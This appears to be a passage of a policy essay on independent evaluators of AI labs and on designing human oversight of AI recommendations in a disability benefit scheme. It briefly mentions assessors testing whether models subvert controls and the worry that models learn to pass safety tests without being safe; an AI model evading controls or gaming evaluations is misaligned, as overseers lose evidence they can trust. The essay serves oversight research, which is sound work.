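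METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These reviews are good evidence that dependence on access hasn't silenced METR, though they are weaker evidence about what it chose not to write.

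### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also published its terms in some detail, so they are easy to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

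| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Who pays | No payment to METR for its first assessment; Anthropic supplied tokens, equipment and workspace | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, because the access rests on its own promise | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any further access |
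| What the company can keep out of the report | Confidential information | Confidential information and all results on internal-only models |
| Who sees the unredacted findings | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

In both arrangements, the developer chooses its evaluator but pays no fee. OpenAI's is better in one respect, because a board committee receives the full findings and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. But the ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since the risks of those models were a large part of the argument for putting evaluators inside companies. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing specific about it.

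Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

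The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. An engineer with a concern would therefore know that her employer would hear about it. Boeing's certification staff had a similar problem, because their questions reached the regulator through managers.

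Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. All of this may be true, but having assessors ask the company's permission to speak to a worried employee doesn't protect that employee.

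The other two agreements show how loosely companies use the word "assessor". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour, but a financial auditor would have an obvious conflict of interest if its client wanted to buy it.

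OpenAI can also request delays before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that a developer should have time to fix findings before the public sees them. This makes more sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit the same day than for a finding that a model tends to deceive its users, which they need to know about. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates the two cases and reserves the usual practice of warning the developer first mainly for security flaws with a specific technical fix.

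### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei made his promise, he cited a precedent in banking, where regulators station supervisors among a bank's employees. In the US, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work inside the largest national banks. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose, refuse or dismiss them. The OCC charges banks compulsory fees, so no bank can withhold money from an examiner it dislikes. If a bank behaves unsafely, the OCC can order it to stop, fine it or remove its managers. A senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank she supervised.

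METR has a desk and extensive access at Anthropic, but no legal powers over it. If METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, Anthropic can disagree and carry on using it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The October announcement improved METR's right to publish but didn't change that. Anthropic and other companies also promised to work with independent evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that general promise leaves each company free to replace one evaluator with another.

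Gyges also objects to METR's personal connections, which METR disclosed. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. The rules for company auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors at least include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

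METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, because its reports are public and bank examination reports are confidential. If Anthropic broke a safety promise, METR could announce it within the limits of the redactions. Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. JPMorgan had OCC examiners on site while its trading unit built up its disastrous portfolio. Still, comparing METR to a bank examiner makes it sound more powerful than it is, because the company it supervises can dismiss it.

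### New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

A law can require audits where access would otherwise be voluntary. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and to post a summary online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to stop using software with a low ratio.

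The city's rules bar auditors who helped build or sell the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. The rules still allow the employer or vendor to choose and pay the auditor.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or outweighs human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer can therefore cite a human recruiter as its reason for not having an audit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had reason to decide that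 the law didn't apply to them.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with a law requiring audits. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors despite the legal requirement. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. METR and Transluce face similar pressure, since the client can make the work harder without asking for a particular answer.

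Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but in the same companies the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. New York's experience is a poor test of compulsory audits because the city left so much to employers and checked so little. It does show that an audit requirement needs a clear scope, a right to data and someone who looks for violations.

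### Proposals for more independent evaluators

The mildest proposal is a common standard for the terms on which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic has its own criteria, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Standards like these make bad contracts easier to spot, but they are voluntary, and a developer who dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator.

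Licensing would address that problem by limiting who may do the work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. But developers would still choose among the licensed bodies, much as bond sellers choose among rating agencies under issuer-pays, and might favour lenient ones. A legal defence would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that was too lenient, but only if it could detect the leniency.

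Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer. The board that inspects American company auditors is already funded this way, through compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. Pooled funding would help AI evaluators who have no wealthy donors, and it could pay for the tokens that METR and others now receive from developers. However, METR and Transluce already refuse payment for their embedded work and still depend on developers for access, which is a harder problem to solve than funding.

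Assigning evaluators to developers would solve the harder half of the problem, provided that a law also gave evaluators a right to access, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another invitation. Random assignment, along with flat fees and back-checks, was part of the reform that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report much more honestly.

The objections to assigning evaluators are stronger for AI than they were for chimneys. One is that a developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen. METR, an evaluator, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry about an evaluator with weaker security.

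Expertise is also scarce. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lottery wouldn't achieve much with only a handful of qualified organisations to choose from. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Assigning evaluators also wouldn't prevent capture, where a supervisor comes to share the outlook of the companies it supervises. An evaluator assigned by the government may still have friends at the developer and hope to work there.

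A more basic problem, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, whereas accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules. When companies report results on safety tests, it is hard to tell whether their models have simply learned to pass those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" suggests a more mature science than exists, and wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue about it.

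This is right about the state of the science, but it conflicts with the developers' wish for secrecy, and the public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most useful at Anthropic. One compromise would be to let a second evaluator examine the same confidential material and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. This would check the first evaluator's work without exposing the material to rivals. However, nothing currently obliges the developer to give a second evaluator access.

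## How the protections could be built into the review of AI outputs

The design below applies evidence from other professions to an organisation that uses AI on thousands of similar cases. Such an organisation is easier to check than an AI developer, where a second evaluator would be checking one judgement about one model, because an outsider can repeat a sample of its work and plant errors in it. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

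Suppose a company runs a disability benefit scheme for a state government and keeps part of the money saved by each refusal. Its software recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim, and 20 overseers approve or override the recommendations. Each overseer reviews 25 claims a day, at 18 minutes each, for 200 days a year, which comes to 5,000 claims per overseer and 100,000 in total.

The software is wrong about 4% of claims, or 200 a year for each overseer. A typical overseer overrides 250 recommendations a year, of which 150 are wrong and 100 are right. She therefore accepts 50 wrong recommendations, which may include recommendations to refuse a claim, and 97% of her final decisions are correct, compared with 96% for the software alone.

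### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that having a human reviewer gives governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

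Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust untested oversight, but it doesn't show that every arrangement fails. Green also cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. She must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control her own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Pressure from a deployer can undermine most of these. A bonus for refusals affects her intentions, a short deadline limits what she can find out, and a sign-off that managers can ignore prevents her from changing the outcome.

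Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that some overseers will lack competence or have bad motives. His principles include written justification, limited terms, group decisions and institutions that check one another. He also distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who review it afterwards, and the benefit scheme needs both.

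### Appointment, pay and random assignment

A separate public body hires the overseers, pays them a flat salary and decides on promotions and dismissals. At $90,000 each, the overseers cost $1.8 million a year. The company pays for them through a compulsory levy of $18 per claim, whether the company pays or refuses the claim. The body shouldn't gain from refusals either, so the state's budget office would be a poor choice.

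The body's software then assigns each claim at random to a qualified overseer, so the company can't send difficult claims to whoever approves most. In Gujarat, random assignment, flat fees and back-checks together removed about four-fifths of the false passes in pollution audits. The design doesn't rotate overseers, because the evidence on rotation from company auditing is mixed and new overseers would know less.

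Random assignment also makes the overseers' records comparable. If each overseer reviews 5,000 claims a year and has a true override rate of 5%, their observed rates will usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%. An overseer with a rate of 2% is treating the same mix of claims differently from her colleagues, although the rate doesn't show who is right.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

On a random tenth of claims, the overseer records her own decision before the software's recommendation appears. She then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision. The order seems to matter, since in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of consumer ratings, AI summaries influenced people more when they appeared before customer reviews than after them.

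Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop people from switching to it later. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, but also in 34% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The system should therefore keep the first decision, so that the body can see how often overseers abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

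*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) also asked workers to choose first, to measure the AI's effect on the final decision. The paper notes that this showed workers that someone was reliably tracking how often they took the AI's advice. In a benefits office, that knowledge could make overseers more careful if the record goes to the separate body, but afraid to disagree if it goes to the company's managers.

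Hiding the AI's recommendation from overseers makes the review only partly blind. Appraisers who knew a house's contract price valued it about 4% higher than those who didn't, and hiding the price would remove that influence. But overseers who can't see the recommendation still know that the company saves money on refusals, so their appointment and pay also have to be independent of the company.

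Unaided decisions also keep overseers in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automated checker and trains its staff accordingly. In the simulations, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. There is some evidence of the same problem in medicine. After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. That study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

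### Planting known errors

The body also puts 100 claims with known wrong recommendations into each overseer's queue every year. It makes them by altering details in old claims, and stops them before they affect a real person. Half of the recommendations are to refuse valid claims, and the other half are to pay invalid ones.

Without planted errors, an overseer may see too few mistakes to stay alert. The workshop instructions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warned participants that the job can be tiring and frustrating, and that errors are hard to find because organisations only use AI systems that are very good at their task.

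The body must also count false alarms, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well someone tells right from wrong:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The typical overseer catches 75% of errors and rejects 2% of correct recommendations, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. A colleague who catches 90% of errors but rejects 20% of correct recommendations has a d′ of about 2.1. With 100 wrong and 100 correct recommendations, even this difference could be partly due to chance.

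Experiments suggest that 75% may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. They often recognised an error without changing their own rating, so the body should score the overseer's final decision as well as whether she noticed a problem.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors.

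The same experiment suggests that planted errors should appear steadily. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly, because the second group was very small and visible failures made no difference overall.

Planted errors can also reveal pressure. Suppose the 20 overseers catch 85% of wrongful payments but only 65% of wrongful refusals. With 1,000 planted errors of each kind, chance can't explain the gap. Wrongful refusals might be harder to spot, so the body should give the same claims to reviewers who have no connection with the company. If those reviewers catch both kinds equally often, the company's overseers are probably leaning towards refusal.

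A planted test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The body should choose the errors itself, using past appeals and mistakes found in real claims, because the company would have reason to suggest ones that are easy to catch.

### Repeating a random sample

An independent team decides a random 5% of claims again, without seeing the recommendation or the overseer's decision. If an overseer wrongly approves 50 claims in a year, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

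1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

At a checking rate of 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of wrong approvals.

| Wrong approvals in a year | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

This calculation assumes that every claim has the same independent chance of selection and that nobody can predict or influence which claims the team picks. The team may also fail to recognise a wrong approval that it selects. If it recognises only half of them, the effective checking rate is 2.5% and the chance of finding at least one of the 50 falls to 72%.

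The 92% applies to a whole year of wrong approvals. Each one still has a 5% chance of being selected, and the 5% is what matters when an overseer is tempted to approve something she knows is wrong. That rate would be enough if her expected penalty outweighed the disadvantages of refusing, but a higher rate might be necessary where the company can still make overrides burdensome for her.

Back-checks measure the whole group's error rate more reliably than any one overseer's. Each year's sample includes an average of 2.5 of a typical overseer's 50 wrong approvals, but about one time in ten it includes five or more. Among 20 equally good overseers, about two would therefore look at least twice as bad as average each year. The body shouldn't discipline anyone based on a single year's sample.

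Disability claims also involve judgement, so the second decision isn't automatically right. The team should have two of its members decide some claims separately. If they disagree with each other on 6% of claims, a 7% disagreement with the overseers is no cause for alarm. A third reviewer can settle the disputed claims.

### Making overrides as easy as approvals

Sterz and colleagues also warn that a reporting duty can deter overrides, so the overseer gives a short reason for every decision, not only for overrides. If an override needs another 20 minutes of phone calls, the body takes that time off her workload. If she overrides 5% of 25 claims a day, this averages 25 minutes a day.

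Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why extra effort favours approval even when no one wants a particular answer. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, h the chance that the overseer would be right on her own, e the cost of her effort, and s the difference to her between a right and a wrong decision. She does better by accepting the AI's answer when

a ≥ h − e/s

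If the effort costs her $2 and a right decision is worth $20 more to her than a wrong one, e/s is 0.1. She will accept an AI that is right 80% of the time even if she would be right 89% of the time.

The researchers then tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in distorted images. Under ordinary pay, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task themselves about 51% of the time. A flat bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves cut this to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many participants gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the image themselves and then giving the AI's answer. A bonus offered only when the AI had low confidence raised accuracy to 65.3% overall, and from 50% to 57% on the images where people usually did better than the AI.

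Paying overseers for each override would encourage them to override claims without good reason, so rewarding accuracy is more promising. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for correct answers made people more likely to override AI advice and more often correct. The body could add a small bonus based on how many planted errors overseers catch and how few false alarms they raise, though it would have to watch for overseers learning to recognise the planted claims.

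The body also sets the daily caseload. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased reliance on AI and seemed to make automation bias more severe, but not significantly more frequent. The experiment used a countdown, whereas an overseer's time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

### Keeping individual override rates from managers

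The company needs to know which kinds of recommendation overseers reject so that it can improve the software, but it doesn't need to know who rejected them. The body therefore removes the overseers' names from the files and gives the company only group totals.

Group totals can still reveal one person's override rate. Suppose a group of 20 overseers has an override rate of 5.0%, and it falls to 4.5% in a month when one of them is on leave. A manager can work out that her rate is about 14.5%, because the other 19 average 4.5%. Quarterly figures rounded to the nearest percentage point would make this harder.

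Each overseer should see her own results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The body also sees the individual rates, but it should judge overseers on whether their decisions were right, not on how often they disagreed with the software. Legal protection from retaliation would still matter, because managers may learn informally who objects most.

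### Signs of pressure in the records

Suppose a manager lets the overseers know that more than one override a day looks excessive. If the true override rate is 5% and claims arrive at random, an overseer who reviews 25 claims a day should make exactly one override on about 36% of days and exactly two on about 23%. Over a year, 20 overseers work 4,000 days between them, so about 1,460 days should have one override and 920 should have two. If 2,300 days have one and 80 have two, the overseers are stopping at one. This bunching would be strong evidence of an unofficial limit, even if every overseer denied that one existed.

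A sudden fall in overrides is harder to interpret. Suppose the company persuades the state to raise the daily caseload from 25 to 30, and the override rate falls from 5% to 3% the following month. With more than 8,000 claims a month, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the company may have improved its software at the same time.

Planted errors help here because their difficulty doesn't depend on the software. If overseers caught 75% of them before the caseload changed and 55% afterwards, they are missing more errors. The body could also compare the office with one that kept the old caseload. If overrides fell by 2 percentage points in the first office and by 0.5 points in the second, from 5% to 4.5%, the difference-in-differences estimate is that the new caseload reduced overrides by 1.5 points. This assumes that overrides would have changed by the same amount in both offices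 if neither caseload had changed.

Neither pattern proves that anyone meant to influence the decisions. Both would justify confidential interviews with overseers and more back-checks in the affected period.

### Cost and delay

The most obvious objection to these protections is their expense. If a full-time employee works 1,500 hours a year, the example requires the following extra work.

| Extra work | Yearly amount | Full-time staff |
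|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the recommendation | 10,000 claims, 6 extra minutes each | 0.7 |
| Reviewing planted errors | 2,000 claims, 18 minutes each | 0.4 |
| Back-checks | 5,000 claims, 30 minutes each | 1.7 |
| Preparing tests, assigning claims and analysing results | Assumed | 2.0 |

The total is about 4.7 people, or $4.26 per claim at the overseers' salary. If the checks halved the 1,000 wrong approvals a year, each error avoided would cost about $850. That would be good value for a disability benefit worth thousands of dollars a year, but not for a $40 claim. The halving is an assumption, so a pilot should measure the actual reduction before a government pays for the checks everywhere.

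Delay is a smaller problem because back-checks can take place after a decision takes effect, and the company can reopen a wrongful refusal and pay what it owes. A claimant who needs the money immediately may still suffer in the meantime, so the most urgent refusals should go to a second reviewer first.

### Overseers who are independent but wrong

A more serious objection is that overseers free from pressure may still make decisions worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, adding the person can therefore lower accuracy.

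In the benefit scheme, the typical overseer corrects 150 wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects 100 of the 4,800 correct ones. By this count, she would do more harm than good if she rejected more than about 3% of the correct recommendations, and that threshold falls as the software becomes more accurate. At the 10% false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*, she would reject 480.

One remedy is to send every override to a second overseer, who doesn't know the first one's answer, and to apply it only if both reject the recommendation. Suppose each overseer catches 75% of errors and rejects 10% of correct recommendations, and their mistakes are independent. Together they correct about 113 wrong recommendations and overturn 48 correct ones, so accuracy improves. Real overseers will often share blind spots, which would make the improvement smaller. The second review also makes overriding harder than approving,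 so the body should send an equal number of randomly chosen approvals through it.

Counting all errors equally may be wrong. If a wrongful refusal leaves someone unable to pay rent, it may be worth accepting several wrongful payments to prevent it. The state should decide how to weigh each kind of error before it sees the results, and publish the decision.

Overrides can also harm particular groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how a lender might override a model's favourable recommendation and leave an applicant from a protected group worse off than if the model had decided alone. Green cites American studies in which judges often overrode algorithms to keep defendants in jail, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The body should therefore compare errors across groups of claimants as well as across overseers.

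### Deployers who drop human review

If human review becomes costly, a company may try to do without it. In the example, removing the 20 overseers would save $1.8 million a year. Laws against "solely" automated decisions don't fully prevent this, because a company can keep one person to approve every output without checking it.

A better rule would apply the levy and the back-checks to decisions whether or not a person reviewed them. The company would then gain nothing from dropping the overseers, and the back-check team could still find the software's errors. Without overseers, the software would decide about 4,000 claims a year wrongly, and a 5% sample would include about 200 of them.

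Sometimes dropping review is the right choice. If tests show that overseers make a certain kind of decision less accurate, the state could openly let the software make those decisions and spend the money saved on back-checks and appeals. Green's requirement for evidence and public approval would stop the company from making that choice alone. Software that refuses claims should have to meet a stricter standard than software that only pays them, since the company profits from refusals.

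### Overseers who lack information

Moving the overseers to a separate body could leave them knowing less, because the company holds the claimants' records and understands its software. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether oversight works depends partly on whether errors can be detected at all.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked short financial summaries against company accounts. It caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a human overseer who can't open the medical records would face a similar limit.

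Overseers need the original evidence more than a longer account of the AI's reasoning, which may not help them. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them the AI's separate conclusions from a car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, participants followed the AI more, although agreement didn't make the AI any more likely to be right. When the conclusions disagreed, participants didn't change their behaviour.

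The overseers should have the full claim file, the software's past errors on similar claims, and the right to contact the claimant and the company's technical staff. If the company doesn't answer an overseer's question within two working days, a refusal of the claim can't take effect and the claimant receives an interim payment. This gives the company a financial reason to answer.

Back-checkers who read the same incomplete file may repeat the overseer's mistake. For part of their sample, perhaps one claim in ten, they should telephone the claimant or the doctor for fresh evidence. In the example, that would be 500 claims a year, enough to show whether the files leave out facts that would have changed the decision.
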